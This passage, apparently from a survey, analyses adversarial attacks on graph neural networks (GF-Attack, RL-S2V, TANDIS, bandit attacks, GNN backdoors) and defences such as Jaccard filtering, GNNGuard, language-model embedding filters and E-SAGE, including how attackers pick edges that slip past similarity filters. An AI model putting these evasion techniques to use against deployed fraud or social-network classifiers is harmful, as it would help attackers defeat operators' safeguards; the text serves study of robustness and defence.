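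Let $\bar{A} = D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$ be the normalised adjacency matrix without self-connections, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … and eigenvectors uᵢ. For a GCN or SGC with K layers, Chang and colleagues use the filter $(\bar{A} + I)^K$. This is close but not equal to Â^K, because a GCN adds the identity before normalising. The filter has the same eigenvectors as Ā, but each eigenvalue λ becomes (λ + 1)^K, which lies between 0 and 2^K because λ lies between −1 and 1. Apart from a rescaling by node degrees, the corresponding value is λ itself for LINE, and the average of λ, λ², …, λ^K for DeepWalk with a window of K steps.

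### The objective

Other researchers had found that the representations such models learn tend to have low rank, which means that a few directions contain nearly all the information. Chang and colleagues conclude that an attacker should damage this property. Let F′ be the filter of the edited graph and F′_T its rank-T approximation, which keeps only the T largest eigenvalues. The attacker wants to increase the distance between the features filtered by each:

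$$\mathcal{L}(A') = \|F'X - F'_T X\|_F^2 = \sum_{i>T} (\lambda'_i + 1)^{2K}\, \|u_i'^{\top} X\|_2^2$$

The norm on the left is the sum of all squared entries. The second expression follows because the eigenvectors are at right angles to each other, and $u_i^{\top} X$ measures how much of the features lies along eigenvector i. Chang and colleagues then replace this sum of products by a product of sums, which is never smaller:

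$$\max_{A'}\ \sum_{i>T} (\lambda'_i + 1)^{2K} \cdot \sum_{i>T} \|u_i^{\top} X\|_2^2$$

This could plausibly track the quality of the representations. In a homophilous graph, the smooth eigenvectors, which have the largest eigenvalues in Ā, carry most of the information about classes, and those with small eigenvalues carry mostly noise. An edit that raises the small eigenvalues lets more noise through. The diagonal of Ā is zero, so its eigenvalues always sum to zero, and an edit that lowers the large ones must raise smaller ones by the same total amount.

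The rest of the argument is heuristic. The objective measures a residual over the whole graph and has no term for the target node or its class. The target affects the attack only because the attacker restricts the search to edges at that node. A larger residual also does not necessarily cause an error, since W may give little weight to the directions that the edit strengthened.

The bound is also loose, and with 128 equal terms it is 128 times the true residual. In an extended version, *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge*, Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021) prove that the residual and the bound both grow when an eigenvalue beyond the T-th grows, if all the eigenvalues beyond the T-th have the same sign. But a flip usually raises some of these eigenvalues and lowers others, and then the residual and the bound can rank two flips differently.

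The extended version writes the second sum in the bound with the eigenvectors of the clean graph, so the sum is the same for every candidate flip and the features have no influence on the ranking. This is awkward because the attack's inventors criticise an earlier method for using only the structure of the graph.

"Low rank" is a loose description of the approximation in practice. Chang and colleagues set n − T to 128, so it discards only the 128 smallest eigenvalues and would have rank 2,357 on the 2,485-node version of Cora. SVD-GCN, the low-rank defence, keeps only a small number of components, so the shared term is little evidence of whether the defence would stop this attack.

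### Scoring the flips

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Ā once, on the clean graph.
2. List every pair that consists of the target and another node. Flipping a pair deletes the edge if there is one and adds it otherwise.
3. For each flip, estimate the new eigenvalues and compute the objective.
4. Make the highest-scoring flips, as many as the budget allows, all at once.

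Like the single-step gradient attack, this ignores how flips interact. The saving comes from the third step. A full eigenvalue computation for each of thousands of candidates would take far too long, so Chang and colleagues use a first-order estimate. For a flip between nodes a and b it reduces to

$$\lambda' \approx \lambda \pm \frac{2u_a u_b - \lambda\,(u_a^2 + u_b^2)}{u^{\top} D u}$$

with a plus sign for an addition and a minus sign for a deletion. Here u solves Au = λDu, which makes it an eigenvector of Ā with each entry divided by the square root of the node's degree. The first term in the numerator accounts for the edge itself and the second for the two degrees that it changes.

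The eight-node graph from the first section consists of two separate groups of four fully connected nodes, so Ā has the eigenvalue 1 twice and −1/3 six times. The eigenvector u that separates the groups is +1 on nodes 1 to 4 and −1 on nodes 5 to 8. Every node has three neighbours, so the estimate's denominator, uᵀDu, is 8 × 3 = 24. Adding an edge between nodes 4 and 5 makes the numerator 2 × (1)(−1) − 1 × (1 + 1) = −4, so the second eigenvalue falls from 1 to an estimated 1 − 4/24 = 0.83. The exact value is (5 + √265)/24 = 0.89, so the estimate has the right sign but overstates the drop by about half, 0.17 against 0.11. The 0.91 in the first section is for Â, which includes self-connections.

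If T = 2, the score excludes the second eigenvalue, but the decrease in that eigenvalue shows up in the other six, whose sum rises from −2 to −1.89 after the edit. With K = 2, the sum of (λ + 1)⁴ over these six rises from 1.19 to 1.58, so the objective reflects the added edge. Deleting the edge between nodes 1 and 4 instead raises this sum to 1.80. An attacker who maximised the objective with exact eigenvalues would therefore choose the deletion, even though the addition lowers node 4's value much further. First-order estimates can favour the addition, depending on which eigenvectors the software returns for the repeated eigenvalue. If the features are exactly ±1, the feature sum is zero and all flips tie, but any noise in the features makes that sum positive. Although this toy graph proves nothing about Cora, it confirms that a higher score need not mean more damage to the target.

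### What one edge achieves

The main alternative is RL-S2V, a reinforcement learning attack introduced in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018). An agent changes a fixed number of edges one at a time. It receives a reward only after the last change, which is 1 if the model misclassifies the target and −1 if it does not. The agent learns a Q-function, a small GNN that predicts the final reward of each possible change. To avoid scoring all n² pairs of nodes, it chooses one end of the edge first and then the other. The agent uses the same Q-function for all targets, so after training it can attack new nodes without further queries.

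Dai and colleagues call an attack "restricted black-box" when the attacker may query the model about some nodes and must then attack others. Chang and colleagues use the same name for a stricter setting in which the attacker sees no predictions. Dai and colleagues' RL-S2V therefore starts with more information than Chang and colleagues' GF-Attack.

In the 2019 experiments, each attack could flip one edge per target, and the GCN and SGC kept the parameters learned on the clean graph. A tenth of the nodes served for training. The GCN's accuracy fell by the following numbers of percentage points:

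| Network | Clean accuracy | Random flip | RL-S2V | GF-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.20% | 1.90 | 5.20 | 7.60 |
| Citeseer | 72.50% | 2.86 | 6.50 | 7.78 |
| Pubmed | 80.40% | 1.75 | 6.40 | 7.96 |

GF-Attack and RL-S2V may not have been compared under the same conditions. On Cora and Pubmed, the accuracies before and after RL-S2V match those published by Dai and colleagues to two decimal places, and on Citeseer the drop differs by only 0.1 points. Their attacker could only delete an edge, and they split the nodes differently. If the figures come from their paper, part of GF-Attack's lead may be due to its being able to add edges, which Chen and colleagues found much more damaging than deleting them.

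GF-Attack's own figures are also uncertain. In the extended version, Chang and colleagues again report a one-edge evasion attack on a two-layer GCN with the same clean accuracies, but accuracy drops by only 4.76 points on Cora and 4.14 on Citeseer. GF-Attack still outperforms RL-S2V, which lowers accuracy by 3.25 and 2.30 points, but its effect is little more than half as large as in the earlier version, and the reason is unclear. Under poisoning, the drops are 5.56 and 8.47 points.

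In the 2019 comparison, GF-Attack did less damage to DeepWalk than A_class did on Cora and Citeseer. Bojchevski and Günnemann had designed A_class for DeepWalk, using only the adjacency matrix. On Cora, GF-Attack lowered accuracy by 5.31 points, against 6.29 for A_class. The gap on Citeseer was only 0.06 points, and on Pubmed GF-Attack did better, by 7.43 points to 3.05. All results for DeepWalk and LINE concern poisoning, because these methods must be retrained to produce vectors for an edited graph. In the extended version, which used different settings for DeepWalk, GF-Attack did better on Cora and A_class did better on Citeseer.

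GF-Attack took 12.8 seconds to process one target in Citeseer, compared with 146.6 for A_class and 222.8 for RL-S2V. The same table gives 42.2 seconds for a simple baseline that picks edges by node degree, although Chang and colleagues describe that baseline as faster than their attack.

Even the higher set of figures is small compared with those for attacks with more access. A drop of 7.6 points from 80.2 means that the GCN classifies about a tenth fewer nodes correctly. One edit flipped 23 to 36 per cent of targets in the surrogate-based attacks described earlier, and the exhaustive search on Cora changed about 80 per cent of predictions. The experiments differ in their targets and training, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a vulnerable edge usually exists and that GF-Attack usually misses it.

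### An independent test, and a defended model

Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, retested GF-Attack and RL-S2V under evasion, alongside their own attack, TANDIS. With one edge, GF-Attack reduced a GCN's accuracy by 5.0 per cent of its original value on Cora and 4.9 per cent on Citeseer, or about 4.1 and 3.6 percentage points. This agrees better with the extended version's evasion results than with the original ones. On Pubmed, however, the relative drop was 36.9 per cent, far more than anyone else has found. The test nodes and permitted edges differed from those of the original experiments, but it's unclear why that would matter only on Pubmed.

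RL-S2V did better here than in the original comparison. With one edge edited on Cora, it beat GF-Attack on all five models except the GCN. With five edges edited, GF-Attack did better on four of the five models.

The extended version of GF-Attack covers five models (GCN, SGC, DeepWalk, LINE and ChebyNet, a GNN with a learned filter), none of them defended. Chang and colleagues do cite the low-rank defence of Entezari and colleagues and call its findings consistent with their own analysis, but they don't attack it. Sharma and colleagues included one defended model, GNNGuard, which gives less weight to neighbours that look dissimilar and which its inventors developed against poisoning. The relative drops under GF-Attack were:

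| Edges changed | Cora, GCN | Cora, GNNGuard | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 20.6% | 35.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 | 36.3% | 30.0% | 52.8% | 28.4% |

GNNGuard roughly halved the damage on Citeseer at the larger budgets and barely reduced it on Cora. This is an easy test for GNNGuard because GF-Attack is not designed to evade defences, and an attacker who knew how GNNGuard works could presumably do more damage. Ten edges is also a large budget in networks where the average node has about four neighbours.

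### What the attacker still has to know

"Restricted" refers only to the attacker's access to the model. GF-Attack still needs the complete adjacency matrix to compute the eigenvalues and, formally, every node's features. These data are available for a public citation network, but a fraudster attacking a payment network would have to know who pays whom across the whole system, which the operator probably guards as carefully as the model.

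The attacker must also know something about the type of model, since a GCN and DeepWalk have different filters. Chang and colleagues weaken this requirement in the extended version. They use the GCN objective against all five models in their main poisoning experiments, and it still beat the other attacks in nearly every case. They also consider an attacker who doesn't know the number of layers, K. When λ is negative, λ + 1 is less than 1, so a larger K makes each term smaller. An objective with a large K is therefore a lower bound on the objective for a model with fewer layers, and the attacker can try to raise that bound instead. Raising a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the true objective rises, but K = 5 gave the strongest attack in most of their tests on models with two to five layers.

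TANDIS doesn't need to know the type of model, or whether the model classifies nodes or predicts links. It looks for edits that change which nodes lie within a few steps of the target. Sharma and colleagues measure this change as one minus the overlap between the old and new neighbourhoods, where the overlap is the number of nodes in both divided by the number in either. Finding the best edits is intractable, so they train one GNN to represent neighbourhoods and a Q-function to predict which edit will distort the target's representation most. By changing one edge, TANDIS lowered a GCN's accuracy by 19.2 per cent on Cora and 33.2 per cent on Citeseer, several times as much as GF-Attack. When more edits were allowed, the two attacks were often close, and GF-Attack sometimes lowered accuracy more. Once trained, TANDIS was over a thousand times faster on Pubmed, where GF-Attack was too slow to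 test with more than one edge.

An attack that uses no theory of how GNNs filter features does surprisingly well. Perhaps almost any edit that gives a low-degree node a very different neighbourhood will work. If so, keeping the architecture secret offers little protection.

Chang and colleagues say that a restricted attacker can't build a surrogate model, because there are no labels to train it on. In *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), the attacker gets around this by assigning pseudo-labels to the nodes and using them to compute gradients, without querying the model. This attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole graph, so it complements GF-Attack more than it competes with it.

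### How much predictions are worth

The experiments of Dai and colleagues give a rough measure of how much access to predictions helps an attacker. Each attack deleted one edge within two steps of its target, and they also tried every such deletion to find the largest possible drop in accuracy. When RL-S2V could query the GCN about the nodes under attack and see only the predicted class, accuracy on Cora fell by 9.8 points out of a possible 10.3. When it had to attack new nodes without queries, accuracy fell by 5.2 points out of a possible 9.4, just over half of the achievable damage. Lack of access mattered less for a model that detects abnormal transactions in a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, where RL-S2V without queries still lowered accuracy by 2.8 points out of a possible 3.0.

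Queries can also make up for not knowing the graph. Wang, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, assume the attacker controls the target node, knows only that node's neighbours, and can query the model for its confidence in each class. These assumptions fit a fraudster with an account and access to a public scoring service much better than GF-Attack's do.

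Their attack keeps a vector v with one entry between 0 and 1 for each possible neighbour. In every round, the attacker adds a small random vector δu to v, flips the edges with the B largest entries, where B is the budget, and queries the model once to get the loss L. The attacker then estimates the gradient as (N/δ)Lu and takes a projected gradient step, as in PGD. A standard method that estimates the gradient one edge at a time needs N + 1 queries per step. Using only one query makes the estimate very noisy.

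Wang and colleagues prove that the attack's regret, its total shortfall compared with using the best edit in every round, grows no faster than √N · T^(3/4) over T queries on a graph of N nodes. The average shortfall per query therefore tends to zero, which neither RL-S2V nor GF-Attack guarantees. But the guarantee is weak at realistic scales. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall is √N / T^(1/4), which falls to 1 only after N² queries, or about 6.2 million on Cora. Before that point the bound is almost uninformative, because the loss is a difference between two probabilities and can't vary by more than 2. With a budget of one edge, an attacker who can query the model would do better to try all 2,484 possible flips.

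## Can adversarial edges be recognised by comparing the nodes they join?

The attacks described above mostly add edges, and mostly between nodes that have little in common. The oldest defences therefore compare the two nodes each edge joins and delete the edge if they are too different. In *Are All Edges Necessary?*, Gu, Li and Chen (2022) trace most such filters to the generally accepted finding that attacks mostly add edges between dissimilar nodes.

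Adding an edge is often easier than deleting one. In *EDoG*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) study white-box evasion and point out that an author can cite any paper but can't remove citations from other people's papers. Additions also succeeded more often in their tests. Attackers prefer to connect dissimilar nodes because a GCN averages over a node's neighbours, and a new neighbour that resembles the target barely changes the average.

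Wu and colleagues give an example from Cora ML, in which Nettack attacked a paper with three neighbours. The attack deleted the edge to a paper with similar words and added edges to two papers that had no words in common with the target.

### Jaccard similarity

In Cora ML and Citeseer, a node's features record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper. The Jaccard similarity of two papers is the number of words that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one:

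$$J_{uv} = \frac{|W_u \cap W_v|}{|W_u \cup W_v|}$$

where W is the set of words in a paper. Suppose that one paper contains the words *graph, neural, attack, edge* and *robust*, and another contains *graph, neural, protein* and *drug*. They share two words out of seven, so J = 2/7, or about 0.29. A third paper with the words *enzyme, cell, tissue* and *dose* has nothing in common with the first, so J = 0.

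Words that occur in neither paper don't count. The vocabulary of Cora ML has 1,433 words, so if shared absences counted as agreement, the first two papers above would agree on 99.7 per cent of the vocabulary and the unrelated pair on 99.4 per cent.

### Deleting edges with no shared words

Wu and colleagues first tried a different defence, which was to make the edge weights trainable. They tested it on a graph that Nettack had edited to attack one node. An ordinary GCN misclassified this node with a confidence of 0.998, but a GCN with trainable edge weights classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Nettack had added all of the edges between this node and nodes that shared no words with it, and most of these edges ended up with low weights.

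Comparing node features directly seemed likely to work as well as learning edge weights, without the extra parameters. It also has an advantage against evasion attacks because they begin after training, when the model can no longer learn edge weights but its owner can still compare features.

The resulting filter computes J for every edge and deletes those with J = 0 before training. This takes only one pass over the edges and added 7.5 seconds to the training time on Cora ML and 3.8 seconds on Citeseer.

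Wu and colleagues tested it on 40 nodes in each network: ten that the model classified with the highest scores, ten with the lowest, and twenty chosen at random. The share of these nodes still classified correctly after each attack was as follows:

| Attack | Cora ML, no filter | Cora ML, filter | Citeseer, no filter | Citeseer, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 0.825 |
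| JSMA | 0 | 0.775 | 0.050 | 0.775 |
| Nettack | 0.025 | 0.600 | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| IG-JSMA | 0 | 0.750 | 0.025 | 0.800 |

The filter hardly changed accuracy on the clean graph, which went from 80.9 to 80.7 per cent on Cora ML and from 69.5 to 69.6 per cent on Citeseer, leaving out a few runs with unusually low accuracy. It undid only part of the damage from attacks. Under IG-JSMA on Cora ML, it raised the average classification margin from −0.897 to 0.397, compared with 0.693 for the same nodes before the attack.

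These are poisoning results, because Wu and colleagues retrained the GCN on each attacked graph. The attacker did not know about the filter. The filter worked against all four attacks, and Wu and colleagues argue from this that the defence does not depend on the attack. But all four attacks could add edges between nodes with zero similarity, and apparently they often did, so the experiments show that the filter works against attackers who don't try to avoid it.

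Under evasion, the model's owner could apply the same filter to the edited graph before each prediction. A deleted edge can't affect a prediction in either setting, so the filter should also stop many evasion attacks by uninformed attackers, although these experiments don't test that.

### GNNGuard

The Jaccard filter keeps an edge between papers that share one word and treats it the same as an edge between papers that share twenty. Jaccard similarity also requires features that are 0 or 1. Gu and colleagues note that cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, is better suited to continuous features.

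Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, use cosine similarity to change the weights of edges inside the GNN. At each layer, GNNGuard compares the current representations $h_u$ and $h_v$ of two connected nodes and computes

$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|}, \qquad \alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{N_u}{N_u + 1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{N_u + 1}$$

The sum runs over the neighbours of u, and $N_u$ is the number of neighbours whose similarity to u is not zero. The weight $\alpha_{uv}$ determines how much neighbour v contributes to u's next representation, and $\alpha_{uu}$ is the weight of u itself.

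Suppose a node has three genuine neighbours with similarities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and an attacker adds one with a similarity of 0.1. A plain average over the node and its four neighbours would give each a weight of 0.20. GNNGuard gives the new neighbour only 0.1/1.1 × 4/5 = 0.07.

A neighbour's weight depends on how similar it is to the node, relative to the node's other neighbours. If a node has one genuine neighbour with a similarity of 0.1, and the attacker adds another with the same similarity, each gets a weight of one third, as in a plain average. The weighting therefore gives no protection to a low-degree node whose genuine neighbours barely resemble it.

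GNNGuard can also drop an edge entirely. The weight $\alpha_{uv}$ usually differs from $\alpha_{vu}$, because the two nodes have different neighbours. A small learned function takes both weights and returns a score for the edge, and GNNGuard sets the edge's weight to zero if the score is below a threshold. Each layer then mixes the resulting weights $\hat{\alpha}$ with those of the layer before:

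$$\omega_{uv}^{(k)} = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{(k-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{(k)}$$

The model learns β, which lies between 0 and 1. Zhang and Zitnik include this memory because dropping many edges at a single layer can make training unstable.

According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the published code differs from this description. It disables the learned function and instead drops every edge whose cosine similarity is below 0.1. It then divides the remaining similarities by their sum, as above, but also applies the exponential function to the results. Because these results lie between 0 and 1, the weights of two surviving neighbours can't differ by more than a factor of 2.72 at this step. In the example with four neighbours, the attacker's edge just survives the cut-off. Its share of the total weight in the first layer is then 0.17 before the usual normalisation by degree, much closer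 to the plain average's 0.20 than to 0.07. In practice, the fixed cut-off probably accounts for most of the defence's effect.

Zhang and Zitnik designed GNNGuard against poisoning and tested it only in that setting. Their experiments cover five kinds of GNN and four datasets, including a graph of human diseases, and compare GNNGuard with three earlier defences. The abstract gives 15.3 per cent as the average improvement over those defences, but the introduction gives it as the maximum, so the typical gain is uncertain. The independent evasion test described in the previous section was less favourable, especially on Cora.

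### Choosing edges that pass the filter

An attacker who knows about a similarity filter can search only among edges that the filter would keep. The Jaccard filter keeps an edge if the two papers share even one word. A paper with the words *graph, enzyme, cell* and *tissue* shares only *graph* with the first paper in the example above, so J = 1/8, or 0.125.

A higher threshold would delete this edge, but also genuine ones. In Wu and colleagues' example, the similar neighbour that Nettack disconnected had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.113 to the target.

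The restriction still leaves the attacker plenty of choice. If every paper in Cora contained 20 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,433, about a quarter of all pairs of papers would share at least one word, so a target would have about 600 permitted partners out of 2,484. The true number may be quite different, because real papers don't use words at random and the attacker would prefer partners from other classes, but the attacker needs only a few harmful neighbours for each target.

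Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to develop their first working attack on the Jaccard filter. They changed Nettack so that it ignores any edge the filter would delete. Gradient attacks needed no change, because an edge the filter deletes doesn't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero. Attacking GNNGuard required a few adjustments to keep the gradients usable.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that deleting edges is disproportionately effective against GNNGuard. A filter can remove edges the attacker added, but it can't restore edges the attacker deleted.

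Some attackers can also change the features. A fraudster who writes a node's text can add a word from the intended neighbour's text.

Even attackers who ignore the filter may get some edges past it. Gu and colleagues say that simple filters find only a relatively small number of the edges that stronger attacks add. Their own best filter compares predictions as well as features. It trains a GCN on the suspect graph and first gives each edge the score

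$$S_{uv} = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}_u \,\|\, \hat{y}_v) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}_v \,\|\, \hat{y}_u)$$

where $\hat{y}_u$ contains the predicted class probabilities for node u. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Edges with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

The attack may have corrupted these predictions, so Gu and colleagues also apply the same measure to the two nodes' features and add the result to the score. They delete only a few edges at first, retrain the GCN, and delete more as its predictions improve. In their poisoning experiments, this usually gave the best protection, especially against strong attacks with large budgets. They used four standard attacks, none of them designed to get past this filter.

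### Graphs in which neighbours differ

A similarity filter assumes homophily. In a heterophilous graph, it deletes many genuine edges and keeps adversarial edges between similar nodes.

Even a homophilous graph contains many edges between classes. In one of the citation networks that Mujkanovic and colleagues used, 80.4 per cent of the 5,069 edges join papers of the same class, and the other 990 or so join papers of different classes. An attacker who may change 5 per cent of the edges can add about 250 more between classes. A filter that detected every edge between classes would flag about four genuine edges for each adversarial one.

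In a citation network, deleting genuine edges by mistake may do little harm, because many of those between classes mislead a GCN too. Wu and colleagues found that deleting edges between dissimilar nodes sometimes improved predictions. The filter helps there by removing misleading edges, whoever added them, so it doesn't need to tell an attack from an unusual citation.

Many edges between dissimilar people in a social network are ordinary, and an operator who wants to identify the attacker needs to distinguish them from adversarial edges. Gu and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which 102 bots sent friend requests to random users of a social network. Almost 20 per cent of the users would accept a total stranger, and about 60 per cent would accept a stranger with whom they had one friend in common.

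Zhang and Zitnik propose a version of GNNGuard for heterophilous graphs that compares nodes' structural roles, meaning the patterns of connections around them, instead of their features. They describe it as the first technique to defend such graphs successfully. It still relies on similarity, so it helps only if genuine neighbours have similar structural roles. It also has to determine these roles from the edges, which the attacker can change.

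A feature filter has nothing to compare in a graph without features, such as Polblogs, a network of political blogs. To train a GCN on Polblogs, Wu and colleagues gave each blog a single feature that no other blog has. The Jaccard and cosine similarities of any two blogs are then zero, so the Jaccard filter would delete all 19,025 edges. Wu and colleagues attacked Polblogs but left it out of their tests of the filter.

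### Similarity from language models

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two texts are related, because papers on the same topic can use different words and papers on different topics can share a common one. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) instead compares embeddings, vectors that a language model computes from each node's text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The paper's filter computes the cosine similarity of the embeddings at the two ends of each edge and deletes the edge if the similarity is below a threshold.

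The filter was tested with two kinds of embedding, TAPE and E5-Large. In TAPE, GPT-3.5 writes explanations of each text, and a smaller language model converts the text and explanations into a vector. E5-Large is an embedding model with about 300 million parameters. The GNN uses the same embeddings as its node features.

All the experiments test poisoning attacks. The attacker sees the graph, the texts and some of the labels, but not the model. The table gives accuracy with TAPE embeddings before and after Mettack, an attack that estimates how each edit will affect the model after training. Mettack could change up to 20 per cent of the edges. Ogbn-products links products that customers buy together on Amazon, and Tape-arxiv23 contains computer-science papers from 2023 or later. The last column is for GraphSAGE, a GNN that keeps a node's own representation separate from the average of its neighbours.

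| Network | GCN, clean graph | GCN, attacked | GCN, attacked and filtered | GraphSAGE, attacked, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Pubmed | 93.1% | 84.9% | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| Ogbn-products | 85.9% | 84.3% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 74.5% | 71.3% | 74.9% | 73.7% |

On every network except Cora, the filter raised the GCN's accuracy slightly above its level on the clean graph, presumably because it also deleted some genuine edges that had lowered its accuracy. With E5-Large, the filter also raised accuracy on Cora, from 80.6 to 81.7 per cent.

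The filter also worked against DICE, a simple attack that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them. When DICE changed 40 per cent of the edges in Tape-arxiv23, the filter raised accuracy with TAPE from 67.1 to 74.7 per cent. This network is a useful test because its papers were published after GPT-3.5's training cutoff, so the model can't have memorised their topics.

But even without a filter, GraphSAGE came within 1.3 points of the filtered GCN on all four networks and did slightly better on Cora. These embeddings contain so much information about the classes that a model can often classify a node without much help from its neighbours. On Pubmed, about 92 per cent of the nodes closest to a given node in TAPE's embedding space share its class, compared with 76 per cent for the ordinary word features.

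Ma and colleagues compare their filter with two other defences, which both use ordinary word features and gave inconsistent results. They don't compare it with the same cosine filter applied to word features, so it is unclear how much better language-model embeddings are than word features at separating adversarial edges from genuine ones.

The filter also depends on a well-chosen threshold. Ma and colleagues find that graphs with more homophily typically need lower thresholds. This finding is hard to apply under poisoning because the defender has only the attacked graph and can't measure the original graph's homophily.

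The attackers in these experiments did not try to get past the filter. An attacker with the same embedding model could compute the similarity of any two nodes and add only edges between nodes whose similarity is above a guessed threshold, much as Mujkanovic and colleagues did with the Jaccard filter. An attacker who controls the texts could also try to change the embeddings. When Ma and colleagues combined Mettack with an attack that rewrites sentences in the training texts, the accuracy of an unfiltered GCN with E5-Large embeddings on Pubmed fell from 84.7 to 77.1 per cent. They report the filter's results only for attacks that change edges alone.

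## Can integrated gradients find the adversarial edges?

A similarity filter compares the nodes at each end of an edge, so an attacker can evade it by connecting nodes that look similar. But an adversarial edge must still affect the model's output to change a prediction. A defender could therefore measure how much each edge contributes to a node's prediction and delete edges with suspiciously large contributions. If a single added edge causes the error, its contribution should stand out.

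Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input, provide such scores. The defender uses them to score the edges of a graph that may already be corrupted, whereas Wu and colleagues, as described earlier, used them on a clean graph to choose which edges to add or delete. Missing edges don't matter here, so the defender doesn't need the fully connected graph, the more doubtful of the two baselines.

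*ATEX-CF* (2026), a paper on explaining GNN predictions, gives a reason to expect integrated gradients to find adversarial edges. It argues that the edges with the largest gradient influence on the target's margin are the most useful to an attacker, so PGD will mostly choose edges that a gradient-based explanation would also rank highly. The argument is only a proof sketch, and it considers gradients before the attack, which may have vanished afterwards. For example, suppose the probability of the wrong class is F(x) = min(1, 4x), where x runs from 0 (edge absent) to 1 (edge present). Adding the edge raises F from 0 to 1, but F is flat at x = 1, so the ordinary gradient there is 0. Integrated gradients give the correct value of 1.

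Occlusion, a simpler method described in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025), also gets this example right. It deletes an edge and records the change in the output. But it fails when either of two edges could cause the error alone. If F(x, y) = min(1, 4x + 4y), deleting either edge leaves F at 1, so both get a score of 0. Integrated gradients give each a score of ½.

### How E-SAGE removes edges

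Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *E-SAGE*, turned this idea into a defence, mainly against backdoor attacks. E-SAGE runs when the model makes a prediction, so it doesn't require retraining or a set of clean examples. For each target node, it does the following:

1. Take the part of the graph within two steps of the target. If this contains more than 300 edges, keep only five randomly chosen neighbours for each of the target's own neighbours, in addition to the target.
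2. Give every edge a weight of 1 in an edge mask, and compute the integrated gradient for each weight along the path from the baseline (typically 0) to 1.
3. Compare the highest score with a threshold, and stop if the score is lower.
4. Otherwise delete that edge and return to step 2, unless the number of deletions has reached a cap.

The threshold depends on the target's degree d:

$$\beta(d) = 0.45 + \frac{0.35}{1 + e^{1.2(d - 3.5)}}$$

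This gives a threshold of 0.78 for a node with one edge, 0.68 for three edges, 0.57 for four, 0.50 for five and 0.45 for eight. Low-degree nodes get a higher threshold because their predictions naturally depend on only a few edges, and a low threshold would delete genuine edges.

E-SAGE caps deletions at a quarter of the target's degree, or one edge if that is more. If a target has four genuine edges and an attacker adds four more, the usual budget for a local attack, its degree becomes eight and E-SAGE can delete at most two edges. At least two adversarial edges remain even if every deletion is correct.

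Whether two deletions are enough depends on how much each adversarial neighbour contributes. In the plain average from the first section, the target and its genuine neighbours contribute +1 each. If the four adversarial neighbours contribute −2 each, the average is (5 − 8)/9 = −0.33, and deleting two of them raises it to (5 − 4)/7 = 0.14, which restores the correct class. If they contribute −3 each, the average is still −0.14 after the deletions. Apart from rounding, the cap allows E-SAGE to delete every adversarial edge only if there are at least three times as many genuine edges as adversarial ones.

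### Results against backdoor attacks

Yuan and colleagues tested E-SAGE against three backdoor attacks. In each, the attacker connects a trigger of three nodes to a target so that the model assigns the target to a class the attacker chose. SBA-Gen generates its triggers randomly, and GTA adapts them to the graph. UGBA also makes the trigger's nodes similar to the nodes they connect to, so that similarity pruning leaves the edges in place.

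The table shows attack success, the share of test nodes that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Each figure is an average over a GCN, GraphSAGE and a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The Flickr network has 89,250 nodes and an average degree of about ten.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Similarity pruning | E-SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GTA | 95.04% | 6.74% | 4.74% |
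| Cora | UGBA | 80.13% | 75.83% | 6.06% |
| Pubmed | GTA | 90.03% | 4.32% | 4.47% |
| Pubmed | UGBA | 93.20% | 92.90% | 6.39% |
| Flickr | GTA | 98.61% | 6.86% | 0.51% |
| Flickr | UGBA | 97.63% | 97.73% | 0.07% |

E-SAGE has a clear advantage against UGBA but not GTA, because similarity pruning already stops most GTA attacks with much less computation. The UGBA results support the central idea that an adversarial edge can be detected by its effect on the model's prediction, even when it joins similar nodes.

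E-SAGE also deletes genuine edges. On models without a backdoor, it lowered accuracy on Cora from 82.88 to 77.65 per cent, while similarity pruning lowered it to 80.25 per cent. The loss was largest for GraphSAGE. On Pubmed and Flickr, E-SAGE did not lower accuracy. Yuan and colleagues explain that the scores of adversarial and genuine edges overlap in Cora, especially at low-degree nodes, but barely overlap in the larger datasets.

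The scores of genuine and adversarial edges are likely to overlap somewhat wherever the graph is informative, because genuine edges then decide the correct prediction for many nodes. A high score shows that an edge is important to the prediction, but not whether an attacker added it.

### Evidence on evasion

A backdoored model learns during training to respond to the trigger, which makes the trigger's edges unusually influential. In an evasion attack, the adversarial edges are absent from training and work through the same averaging as genuine ones. E-SAGE's success against backdoors therefore doesn't guarantee that adversarial edges will stand out under evasion.

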